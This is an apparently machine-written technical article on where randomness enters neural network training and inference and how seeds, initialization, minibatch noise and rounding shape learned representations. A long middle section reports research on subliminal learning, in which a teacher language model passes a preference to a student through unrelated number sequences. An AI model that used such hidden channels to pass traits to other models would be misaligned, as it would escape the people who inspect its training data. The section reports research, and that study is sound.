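# Sources of randomness in neural networks and what each does to learned representations, evaluations and audits

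## What "random" can mean for a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. A training procedure sets these constants through small corrections over many examples, using random numbers along the way. A finished language model also uses random numbers when it picks its words. Much of the randomness occurs only during training, and some of what looks like randomness in a finished system involves no random numbers. People who call neural networks random, stochastic or nondeterministic sometimes conflate these cases and infer that whatever a network has learned must be arbitrary.

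### Three steps in the life of a network

The adjustable constants are the weights, which are arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for one input to the network, and a forward pass is one computation from input to output with the weights held fixed. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a layer's representation as a table of activations with one row per input and one column per unit. "Encoding" means the same thing but emphasizes how the activations stand for properties of the inputs.

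Training repeats a short loop. The program takes a small batch of examples (a minibatch), runs a forward pass, measures the error, computes which direction to change each weight to reduce that error, and moves every weight slightly that way. After many repetitions the loop stops, and the weights stay fixed. A training run is the whole process from starting weights to final weights.

With the training data and the recipe held constant, the whole history fits in three lines:

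1. final weights = training(starting weights, training noise)
2. activations = f(final weights, input)
3. output token ~ a probability distribution computed from the activations

A token is a word or part of a word, and "~" means "drawn from". The third line applies to systems that generate text. An image classifier usually just reports the class with the highest score.

The random starting weights are the first argument of line 1. The training noise in the same line includes the random order in which examples fall into minibatches and dropout, which sets some activations to zero at random during training. The "~" in line 3 represents the random choice of output tokens. Rounding has no symbol because the formulas describe exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform. Rounding differences can enter wherever the machine adds numbers, in both line 1 and line 2. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*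 (2026) adopts a common classification from earlier work by Pham and colleagues, which calls the deliberate sources of variation in training "algorithmic" and the hardware ones "implementation-level".

Line 2 contains no random term. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a trained network with fixed weights as deterministic in theory.

### Stochastic encodings

The claim that a network's encoding is stochastic has an exact meaning. Hold the weights and the input fixed and ask for the probability distribution of the activations. If that distribution has any spread, so that the same input can give different activations on different occasions, the encoding is stochastic. For a deterministic network the distribution collapses to a spike at a single point, which *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) writes as

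p(z | x) = δ(z − f(x)),

where z is the activations, x the input, and δ a distribution with all its mass at zero.

Some networks have a stochastic encoding by design. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code, often a much shorter one, and then rebuilds the input from the code. In the variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, the first half of the network computes a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single code. The code itself is then

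z = μ + σ × ε,

with ε a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. Show such a network the same photograph twice and it will produce two slightly different codes. But μ and σ are ordinary fixed functions of the photograph and the weights. All the randomness sits in ε, which is in effect a second input, and *On the advantages of stochastic encoders* (2021) describes stochastic encoders in general in just this way, as encoders that take the data plus a source of randomness. Supply the same ε again and the same code comes back.

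A network with dropout also meets the definition, but only during training. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, and the dropout layer then passes its input through unchanged.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has no ε in its ordinary form. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through its forward pass operation by operation and find matrix products, weighted sums and normalisations, with no branch that depends on a random draw. Even in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, the choice of sub-network is computed from the data. The encoding is fixed only up to rounding, because the last digits of a sum can depend on the order of addition. A language model also takes its own earlier output as input, so once two runs have drawn different tokens, their later activations will differ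 too. They differ because the inputs now differ, and the encoding is still a fixed function of the input.

The best-known use of "stochastic" in this area concerns line 3. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied the phrase "stochastic parrot" to systems that stitch linguistic forms together "according to probabilistic information about how they combine". In *Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post, Bender describes the phrase as an attempt to make vivid what language models do when people use them to synthesize text. Their argument is about text and meaning, and it is compatible with the activations being deterministic.

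Researchers around 2017 tracked the mutual information between a network's input and a hidden layer, which is roughly how much the activations reveal about the input, and reported that it fell during training. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that the true mutual information in those networks could not fall. If the activations are a fixed function of the input, with no randomness added, and different inputs get different activations, then the activations identify the input completely. The mutual information is then infinite for continuous inputs and constant for a finite set. One of the original experiments used 4,096 equally likely inputs, so the constant is ln 4,096, or about 8.3. The reported decline came from sorting activations into coarse bins, and it reflected the activations for inputs of the same class moving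 closer together.

Goldfeld and colleagues had to make the encoding stochastic to get a quantity that could change, so they added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit. On a handwritten-digit task, the network made about 50 errors with no noise or with noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.1, and about 2,200 when the standard deviation was 0.5. A classifier can therefore tolerate a mildly stochastic encoding.

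### Seeds

Computers seldom use physical chance to produce the random numbers used in neural networks. They use a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output has the statistical properties of random draws. A starting number, called the seed, determines the entire sequence. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this with GPT-2, a small early language model. Two separate copies run on an ordinary processor, and each samples forty tokens using its own generator with the same seed. If the software is matched, the two texts should be identical.

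A seed reproduces the same random draws only if the program makes them in the same order. When several parts of a program share one generator, a single extra draw in one part shifts everything after it. To study one source at a time, experimenters therefore give each source its own seed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, did this for image classifiers, varying one seed over 100 training runs while keeping the others constant. *The FID Lottery* (2026), a study of image generators, similarly uses separate generators for starting weights, data order and the noise in the training objective. One of its controls fixes all three across 24 retrainings. The remaining variation comes from the order in which several GPUs add up their numbers.

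No seed controls that last kind of variation. Summers and Dinneen could only turn it off, by setting the software library to use deterministic routines, which made those operations about 15% slower.

### Random, unpredictable, unrepeatable, arbitrary

In everyday speech, "random" and "by chance" mean roughly the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* distinguishes them and treats chance as a feature of the process that produced an outcome. For example, a coin lands heads by chance if someone tosses it normally, but not if someone places it heads up. For neural networks, a workable convention is to use "random" to describe the process too, and to call a quantity random when a procedure draws it from a probability distribution, even if the draw is pseudo-random.

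Calling starting weights from a generator "random" seems harmless here, because training only needs numbers with the right statistics. The philosopher Thomas Icard describes a stricter mathematical theory, on which an object is random to the extent that it has no short description. Billions of generated weights have a short description, which is the generator's code plus the seed. *Randomness is Unpredictability* (Eagle, 2005) gives a standard that the weights meet more easily. It treats randomness as a special case of a process being unpredictable, and anyone who lacks the seed cannot predict the draws.

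Unpredictability depends on what an observer knows or can work out. A training run with every seed fixed and deterministic arithmetic ends at the same weights each time, but nobody can say what those weights will be without running it.

Whether a result is repeatable depends on which conditions a person controls. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a language-model server that always picks the most probable token and so makes no random draws. Given exactly the same set of requests, the server returns the same results. But each user controls only one request, and the other requests being processed affect how the server rounds its sums. The user therefore can't reliably repeat an answer, even though nothing random happens inside the forward pass. It is just as common for an output to be random but repeatable, as sampled text is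 when the seed and other conditions match. Repeatability also depends on which outputs are compared. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), token probabilities can shift between runs even when the generated text does not change.

A feature of an encoding is arbitrary if the network could have had a different one and done its task equally well. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) makes this precise using the representational similarity matrix, a table of how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs. It calls a representation task-specific if the training data fully determine that table, and task-agnostic if the table depends on which particular weights the network happens to have. The definition does not involve chance, and a random start need not produce an arbitrary result. For example, Summers and Dinneen note that linear models without hidden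 layers always converge to a global minimum with a suitable training schedule. Conversely, if every laboratory used the same starting weights, the start would not be random, but which unit detects which pattern would still be arbitrary.

### How two training runs can differ

If two runs use the same data and recipe but different seeds, and their final weights differ, we can conclude very little from that difference alone, because different weights can compute the same function. Braun and colleagues analyse the simplest network that shows this, which has two layers and no nonlinearity. Its hidden activations are h = W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. If we replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the output stays exactly the same because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, but the hidden activations become Qh. If H collects the activations for all inputs, the similarity table changes from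 HᵀH to HᵀQᵀQH.

If Q only reorders the units or rotates the axes, QᵀQ is the identity and the table does not change either, so the two networks differ only in labels. Reordering hidden units along with their connections also leaves the outputs and the table unchanged in nonlinear networks. If Q stretches some directions and shrinks others, the table does change. Inputs that are close together in one network may then be far apart in the other, although both compute the same outputs, so the networks use different codes for the same function. If the product W₂W₁ differs, the networks compute different functions and can give different answers.

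The line between labels and code is partly a matter of judgement, and Klabunde and colleagues report a disagreement about where to draw it. Raghu and colleagues argued for treating representations as equivalent under any invertible linear map, because a following linear layer could undo the map. Kornblith and colleagues objected that training is sensitive to such maps and argued that equivalence under rotations and reflections is the better standard. The division above follows Kornblith and colleagues.

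With real networks, it can be hard to tell whether two networks have the same hidden units in a different order or codes with little in common. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two small networks that learned the same elliptical boundary, each with an accuracy of about 0.99. The lines that their hidden units draw through the input space do not match when the units are compared by number, unit 1 with unit 1 and so on. Either case would produce this mismatch.

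Two networks can also have similar scores without computing the same function. When Summers and Dinneen varied only the starting weights of their image classifiers, accuracy stayed close to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, yet two of these networks disagreed on about 10.7% of the test images on average. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), starting weights and data order made no difference to accuracy on data like the training data but did change behaviour on data of a different kind. Saying that two networks compute "the same function" therefore always means that they do so on some set of inputs.

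The five sources differ in when they act and in whether reusing a seed reproduces the same randomness. The last column lists an empirical question about what each source can change.

| Source | When it acts | Does a seed replay it? | What can it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | Once, before training | Yes | Only which unit takes which role, or also the code and the function? |
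| Minibatch order | At every training step | Yes | Do different orders lead to different solutions, or does their effect average out? |
| Dropout | At every training step; normally off afterwards | Yes | Does noise inside the network favour some codes over others? |
| Choice of output tokens | At each generated token, after training | Yes, if the probabilities are identical | How far can one different token alter the rest of an answer? |
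| Rounding differences | During training and whenever the model runs | No; deterministic routines can remove some of them | Can errors in the last digits grow large enough to matter? |

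## Random starting weights

Training adjusts existing weights, so a program has to give every weight a value before the first step. Giving them all the same value doesn't work, and a network small enough to compute by hand shows why.

### Why the starting weights have to differ

The network has one input x, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, w₁x), h₂ = max(0, w₂x), y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

The network's task is to output |x|, the absolute value of x. It can do this exactly with w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 1. The first unit then handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones.

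If all four weights start at 0.5 and the input is x = 1 with target 1, both hidden units output 0.5, the network's output y is 0.5, and the error, y − target, is −0.5. With the loss ½(y − target)², the gradient is error × v₁ × x = −0.25 for w₁ and error × v₂ × x = −0.25 for w₂. The gradient for each output weight is also −0.25. With a step size of 0.1, all four weights move to 0.525. They are still equal, so the next gradients are equal too, and the two units never differ. For x = −1, both units output zero and every gradient is zero. The network ends up computing max(0, x), which one unit could have done alone. Starting every weight at exactly zero is worse, because then no weight ever moves.

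Unequal starting weights end the deadlock, which is called symmetry breaking. With w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.3, the second unit responds to x = −1. The output there is 0.15 instead of 1, so the gradient makes w₂ more negative until the unit covers the negative inputs. A fixed list of unequal numbers would also work, but random draws are a convenient way to get billions of them without an accidental pattern.

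Even in this tiny network, the starting weights can determine which function the network learns. If w₁ and w₂ both start positive, neither unit responds to negative inputs, and the network gets stuck at max(0, x) although the weights are unequal. If both start negative, it gets stuck at max(0, −x). If each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, half of all starts fail. With ten hidden units, the chance that all the weights share a sign falls to 1 in 512, which helps explain why networks with spare units train more reliably.

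The size of the draws matters as well. A unit with n inputs computes z = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. If the weights are independent with mean zero, the variance of z is n × Var(w) × E[x²]. Suppose the inputs come from an earlier layer that also applies max(0, ·). That operation sets about half of its values to zero, so E[x²] is half the variance of the earlier layer's sums. The variance therefore stays the same from layer to layer if

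Var(w) = 2/n,

a rule that Kaiming He and colleagues proposed in 2015. For a unit with 512 inputs it gives weights with a standard deviation of 0.0625. With half that variance, the variance of the signal would halve at every layer and shrink about a million-fold over twenty layers. People choose the scale of the starting weights, then, and the seed only picks the particular draw.

Swapping the two starting values in the small example, so that w₁ = −0.3 and w₂ = 0.5, produces the same network with the units' roles exchanged. This is an example of the permutation symmetry of hidden layers. A layer with n hidden units has n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), all computing the same function with the same error. Ten units have 3,628,800 orderings, and 512 units have more than 10¹¹⁶⁶. The starting weights of all units in a layer come from the same distribution, so training is equally likely to produce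 any ordering. Unit 17 of one network is therefore no more likely to match unit 17 of another than to match any other unit in that layer.

### Two features on one neuron

The random starting weights affect the order of the units, which anyone inspecting a network can ignore, but they can also affect how many things a single unit represents. Researchers call a unit, or neuron, polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, such as French text and car wheels. The usual explanation is that the network has more features to represent than neurons, so some features have to share a neuron. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) describe a second cause, which operates even when neurons are plentiful, and call the result incidental polysemanticity.

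The toy network is an autoencoder with n features and m hidden neurons, where m is at least n. Each training input contains exactly one feature. Feature i has an encoding Wᵢ, a list of m weights that gives the activation the feature causes in each neuron. These weights start as small random numbers. When feature i is present, the network's output for feature j is max(0, Wᵢ·Wⱼ). For the network to rebuild its inputs correctly, every encoding must have length 1 and no two encodings can have a positive inner product. A penalty of strength λ on the total activation favours encodings that use few neurons.

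Leaving aside constants and the influence of other features, training changes the size of each nonzero weight at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) × |Wᵢₖ| − λ,

where Wᵢₖ is the weight of feature i on neuron k. The growth term is proportional to the weight's present size, while the penalty is the same for all. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) grow and weights below it shrink. As the encoding approaches length 1 this threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one remains. The neuron that happened to have the largest weight for the feature at the start usually ends up representing it.

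Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, their inner product becomes positive, the network confuses the two features, and training moves the weaker one to another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the inner product is negative, max(0, ·) sets it to zero, and there is no error to correct. Both weights keep growing, one to about +1 and the other to about −1. A positive activation of the neuron then represents one feature, and a negative activation represents the other.

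With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and each pair produces a polysemantic neuron with probability 1/(2m), so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, that is 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096. When Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, the counts followed the formula fairly closely. The network would need more than 16,000 neurons for the expected number to fall below one.

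The effect depends partly on the toy data, in which no input contains two features at once. If both features of a shared neuron appeared together, +1 and −1 would cancel and the network would lose both, so training would tend to separate them. The effect therefore probably occurs mainly with features that rarely appear together. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats the mechanism as established in stylised settings and notes that Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models. It adds that mixed responses alone do not reveal their cause. To show that a network represents more features than it has neurons, a researcher has to recover more features than neurons from the activations.

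A different seed would pair different features on the same neuron. Two features that share a neuron in this way have exactly opposite activations, whereas two features on separate neurons have unrelated ones, so no reordering or rotation turns one arrangement into the other. The random start can therefore change the representation itself, at least in this toy network.

### How much of the start survives training

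An untrained network is already biased towards certain tokens. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed sequences of random tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which next token each network ranked highest. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, an unbiased network would rank any given token highest about 0.002% of the time. A GPT-2-style network with 1.2 billion weights ranked the same token highest in 4% to 10% of cases, depending on the seed and the sequence length. That token was always number 23,062 with seed 42 and number 20,694 with seed 43. Small LLaMA-style networks showed a much weaker bias, with the most common token ranked highest in less than 0.1% of cases.

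Li and colleagues trace the bias to the nonlinear functions inside the network. A function such as max(0, ·) never gives a negative output, so the activation vectors for any two inputs tend to point in similar directions. They prove that for two independent random inputs, the expected cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) is 1/π, about 0.32, after one simplified layer and approaches 1 as layers are added. With tanh, which is symmetric around zero, it stays at 0. In an untrained network, attention, the operation that combines information across tokens, is close to plain averaging, which cancels what is specific to each token and keeps what the tokens share. In the simplified model, one averaging step over 128 tokens raises the similarity from about 0.31 to 0.98. The random weights determine which direction all inputs share, and therefore which token ranks highest.

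A trace of the starting weights survives training. Li and colleagues used it to build a test called SeedPrint, which feeds the same random inputs to two models and finds the hidden dimensions with the highest average activation in both. It then checks whether the two models' activations on those dimensions are more correlated than noise would be. For four seeds, they compared the untrained network with the same network after training on about 10 billion tokens. All four pairs passed, with p-values from 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.0006 on one of their two statistical tests. When they compared a trained network with a different seed's starting weights, no pair had a p-value below their threshold of 0.01, even though all the trained networks had seen the same data in the same order.

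The correlations behind these p-values are small, and a detectable trace may have no practical effect on behaviour. Li and colleagues also matched LLaMA-2-7B with its fine-tuned descendants, including one trained on 48 billion more tokens. This shows that the test can establish descent from a finished model, but it is weaker evidence about the random start because those models also share all of LLaMA-2's original training.

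Starting weights also have a slight but detectable effect on generated text. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three language models with a billion weights each on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Each model continued a large set of web-page openings, and a separately trained classifier predicted which model had written each text. Chance accuracy was 33.3%. A classifier that only counted word pieces reached 38.0%, and a transformer classifier reached 39.9%. When Suzuki and colleagues varied both the starting weights and the data order, accuracy was 44.5% and 46.1%, respectively. The word-piece classifier detected a change of data order more easily than a change of starting weights. The transformer classifier identified texts from six publicly released model families 85% of the time, against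 a chance rate of 16.7%.

An accuracy of 39.9% on single texts is low, but over thousands of texts this small edge would be enough to tell the models apart. The differences also fade with training. When Suzuki and colleagues extended training to a trillion tokens, the classifier did worse as training went on, whether the models differed in their starting weights or in data order. Li and colleagues compared untrained and trained networks directly, but they used about a hundredth as many tokens, so their comparison doesn't show how strong the seed's trace is after a long training run.

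How quickly training erases the effect of the starting weights depends on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with the scale of the starting weights varied from 0.1 to 2.5, and used the spread in test accuracy to measure how much of that effect remained. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, accuracy was 85.0% at the smallest scale and 58.6% at the largest. All these networks classified more than 99.5% of their training images correctly, and extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed the spread. With Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight, the spread was 4.3 points. With a well-tuned standard recipe, which has a higher learning rate and weight decay (a steady shrinking of all weights), the spread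 was 0.0 points.

Das and colleagues explain this with a network that computes uvx from an input x and two weights, u and v. If training takes infinitely small steps, u² − v² never changes, because each step changes u² and v² by the same amount. If the network has to learn uv = 1, training that starts at u = v = 0.5 ends at u = v = 1, while training that starts at u = 2, v = 0 ends near u = 2.06, v = 0.49. Both trained networks compute the same function, but the hidden activation ux is about twice as large in the second. Weight decay of strength λ makes u² − v² decay as e^(−2λt), where t is training time.

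From this the paper derives clocks that measure forgetting by the learning rates used rather than by passes through the data. For weight decay, the clock is the decay strength λ times the sum of all learning rates used. In the paper's image networks, a spread of 17.4 points remained when this clock read 0.94, and less than one point remained when it read 4.7. For plain gradient descent, the clock is the sum of the squared learning rates divided by the batch size, so it increases very slowly at a low learning rate. The formulas are proved only for linear networks, so the paper offers them as an organising principle.

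The study varies the scale of the starting weights, which the experimenter chooses, and averages accuracy over ten seeds at each scale. A spread of zero therefore means that the scale no longer affects average accuracy. Different draws can still lead to different networks, as they did for Summers and Dinneen's image classifiers.

### Subliminal learning

The strongest claim about the influence of starting weights comes from Cloud and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a language model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when the output has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, a "teacher" model with a strong preference, say for cats, writes sequences of numbers. The experimenters filter the sequences and train a "student" model on them, and the student then starts to prefer cats. According to *Subliminal Learning is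 a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from independent weights, which suggested that a trait passes through unrelated data only if teacher and student share starting weights.

They supported this with an argument about gradients. In its simplest form, teacher and student both begin at weights θ₀. Acquiring the trait moves the teacher by a small amount Δ. On any input x, the teacher's output then changes by about JΔ, where J is the table of how strongly each output responds to each weight at θ₀. Now train the student to match the teacher's outputs on x, with a squared-error loss and step size η. Its first step is

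ηJᵀJΔ,

and the inner product of this step with the teacher's own movement is η‖JΔ‖², which can never be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever x is about. If the teacher acquired the trait by one small gradient step, the student's step also tends to strengthen the trait. A student that begins elsewhere has a different J, and the guarantee is gone.

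The argument shows that a common start is sufficient for this alignment, assuming small steps and full access to the teacher's outputs, but it does not show that a common start is necessary. Cloud and colleagues based the claim of necessity on the experiments in which transfer failed. In the language-model experiments, θ₀ is a finished, pretrained model, not a set of random starting weights. Two models can share their random starting weights and still differ a great deal by the end of pretraining.

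Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that accidental structure in the weights carries the trait. In their account, a teacher's preference for owls changes the numbers it generates through connections with no semantic meaning, and a student with the same connections can acquire the preference from those numbers. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The transfer grew 1.9-fold in a Gemma model and 1.3-fold in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful connections carried the trait. Their account requires teacher and student to have the same starting weights, but this experiment did not test pairs with different ones.

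*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and the PolyPythias, which are retrainings of it with other seeds. The released models that were supposed to differ only in their starting weights had all trained from the same start. Their weights differed at step 0 but matched the original Pythia's exactly at step 1. Tang and colleagues therefore trained new models with different starting weights.

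Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal, then had them write number sequences. Each student trained on 10,000 of these sequences, while a control student trained on sequences from the same model without the preference. The effect is the student's probability of naming the animal minus the control's. They tried many training settings for each pair of models, and counted a student as a success only if it was more likely to name the animal than every control for the same pair and animal. They repeated the experiment with OLMo models of a billion weights, varying the training corpus instead of the data order.

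| Teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median effect among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the finished model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: start, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not start | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the finished model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: start, but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus, but not start | 48% | 3.4 |
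| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

The counts are good evidence that transfer can happen without a shared start. In the Pythia row where teacher and student share neither, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control. If the teacher's preference made no difference, the count would be below about 586 in 95% of cases.

The medians leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. When models shared neither starting weights nor data order, 81% of students failed to do so. The median of 0.8 points therefore describes only the other 19%, and the typical student did worse. Leaving out the failures makes the gap between the first row and the others look smaller than it is.

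The pooled medians also mix animals in different proportions. Dog preferences transferred best, and they make up 63% of the successes where models shared only their starting weights but 19% where models shared neither. Within each animal, the medians differ less than the pooled 6.0 and 0.8: they are 10.4 and 5.6 for dogs, 2.1 and 0.9 for cats, 1.5 and 0.5 for lions, and 0.4 in both cases for pigs.

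Tang and colleagues also compared the conditions using all students, successful or not, with matched training settings. Averaged over the four animals, Pythia models that shared only the start transferred 2.2 points more than models that shared neither, a small but statistically clear advantage. Sharing the finished model added another 32 points. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having nearly the same weights when fine-tuning begins, and only a little from the random draw before pretraining, which is consistent with the gradient argument. Another retraining, which used Pythia's original starting weights and data order but different hardware, supports this conclusion. Transfer between that model and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders.

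In OLMo, sharing starting weights gave no detectable advantage. Perhaps changing the corpus removes more of the starting weights' influence than changing the data order does, but this is a guess, because the experiments also differ in model size and in the animal.

Tang and colleagues also tried training in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the teacher's full probabilities for each next token. Every student beat its control in all four Pythia conditions, and students that shared the teacher's model had no consistent advantage. But these probabilities include the teacher's probability for the animal's name, so the data are less unrelated to the animal than the number sequences are. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from a version of this training that used only the teacher's top-ranked tokens, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained from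 a Pythia-160M teacher to a larger Pythia-410M student.

It is uncertain how far the number results extend beyond small models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teachers' numbers with independent random draws that matched only how often each number occurred. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across responses, which keeps their frequencies, removed most of the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Number frequencies may therefore account for much of the transfer between Pythia models but matter less in larger models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, so those effects are a poor guide to ordinary fine-tuning.

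## Minibatch noise and dropout

Two networks that start with identical weights still end up different if their training runs draw different random numbers. Most of those draws determine which examples go into each minibatch, and some training recipes also use dropout. Both kinds of randomness normally stop when training ends, so they can affect a finished network only through their effect on its weights.

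### The error in a minibatch gradient

Ideally, each training step would use the gradient averaged over all n training examples. That would mean running every example through the network before each small correction, so training programs average over B randomly chosen examples instead. For a single weight, let gᵢ be the gradient on example i, ḡ the mean over all n examples, and σ² the variance of the gᵢ around that mean. If the program picks the B examples independently, each pick has expected value ḡ and variance σ², so their average has

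expected value ḡ and variance σ²/B.

The minibatch gradient is therefore the full gradient plus an error that is zero on average. The typical size of the error is σ/√B, so halving it takes four times as many examples. In practice, programs usually deal out the examples without repeats, like cards from a shuffled pack. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Noisy Gradient Descent that Generalizes as SGD*, derive the exact variance for that case, which for one weight comes to

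(σ²/B) × (n − B)/(n − 1).

This is almost the same for small batches and reaches zero when the batch contains every example.

Suppose four examples have gradients −1, 1, 3 and 5. The full gradient is 2 and σ² is 5. With a batch of one, the variance is 5, and the example with gradient −1 moves the weight in the wrong direction. The six possible batches of two different examples have averages 0, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. These still average 2, but their variance is only 10/6, or about 1.67. A batch of four always gives exactly 2.

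In large models, minibatch noise can be larger than the gradient. *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training* (2026) estimated the slope of the loss along one fixed direction for Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights, using 200 batches of each size from 2 to 256. On a sentiment task, the noise exceeded the typical slope until batches reached about 128 to 256 examples, and training with smaller batches was unstable.

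### Data order and noise size

One training step moves a weight by the learning rate η times the gradient, so the minibatch error adds a variance of η²σ²/B to the weight's position. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the errors of different batches are roughly independent, their variances add up to about ησ²/B over that distance. The accumulated noise therefore depends on the ratio η/B. *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning* (Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart, 2023) calls this ratio the temperature. With small batches, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the accumulated noise unchanged.

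The experimenter sets the strength of minibatch noise through the learning rate and batch size, just as they choose the scale of the starting weights. The seed only determines the order of the examples, so two runs with the same learning rate and batch size but different seeds have equally strong noise.

A new data order separates two runs quickly. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, copied checkpoints of a small language model with 77 million weights and continued training the copies with different batch orders. After 200 steps, the copies' weight updates differed by about 1.43 times the length of one update. Two unrelated updates of equal length would differ by √2, or about 1.41, times that length, so the copies' updates were essentially unrelated. When the copies instead received identical batches after a single tiny change to the weights, the average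 difference was about 0.5. A new order introduces differences at every step, whereas a one-time change matters only if training amplifies it.

Unrelated steps can still lead to similar places, because much of each step is noise that later steps cancel. The reordered copies' losses on held-out text differed by about 0.5 nats, a large gap for a model whose loss fell only from 5.48 to 3.92 between the first and last checkpoints tested. But the copies were trained for 200 steps from an unfinished checkpoint, which may exaggerate the lasting effect. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared whole training runs of Pythia models, using a random order and three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the runs went through the same sequence of learning phases. The order changed how long a model spent in each phase and which data it saw there, and differences in training stability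 between orders were smaller in larger models. Sorting by difficulty also sorted the text by source, so the experiment can't separate the effects of difficulty and source.

### Training without the noise

Researchers had long observed that networks trained with small batches did better on new data than those trained with large ones. Many took this to mean that minibatch noise was essential, perhaps because it moved networks out of narrow minima, where a small change to the weights raises the error sharply. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this by removing the noise. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and computed every gradient on all 50,000 training images.

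| Training method | Weight updates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Minibatches of 128 images | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| All images at every step, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and a doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

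Gradient clipping limits the length of the gradient, here to 0.25, so that a sudden spike in the loss doesn't cause a huge step. The penalty imitates a side effect of minibatch training. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, because its steps are not infinitely small, minibatch training behaves approximately as if it minimised

loss + (η/4) × the average of ‖batch gradient‖² over all batches.

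The average squared batch gradient equals the squared full gradient plus the variance of the minibatch error. In the four-example case with batches of one, it is (1 + 1 + 9 + 25)/4 = 9, which is 2² + 5. The penalty therefore favours weights at which the examples have similar gradients. Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty on fixed blocks of images, without random draws. Adding it to ordinary minibatch training raised accuracy only from 95.70% to 95.81%, which suggests that minibatch training already had most of the penalty's benefit.

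These runs still used random image crops and flips. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues prepared ten altered versions of each image in advance and kept them fixed. Full-batch training then reached 95.11% in a single run, against 95.20% for minibatch training on the same images. This result shows that good performance does not always require minibatch noise, but it comes from a small image benchmark and needed ten times as many passes through the data.

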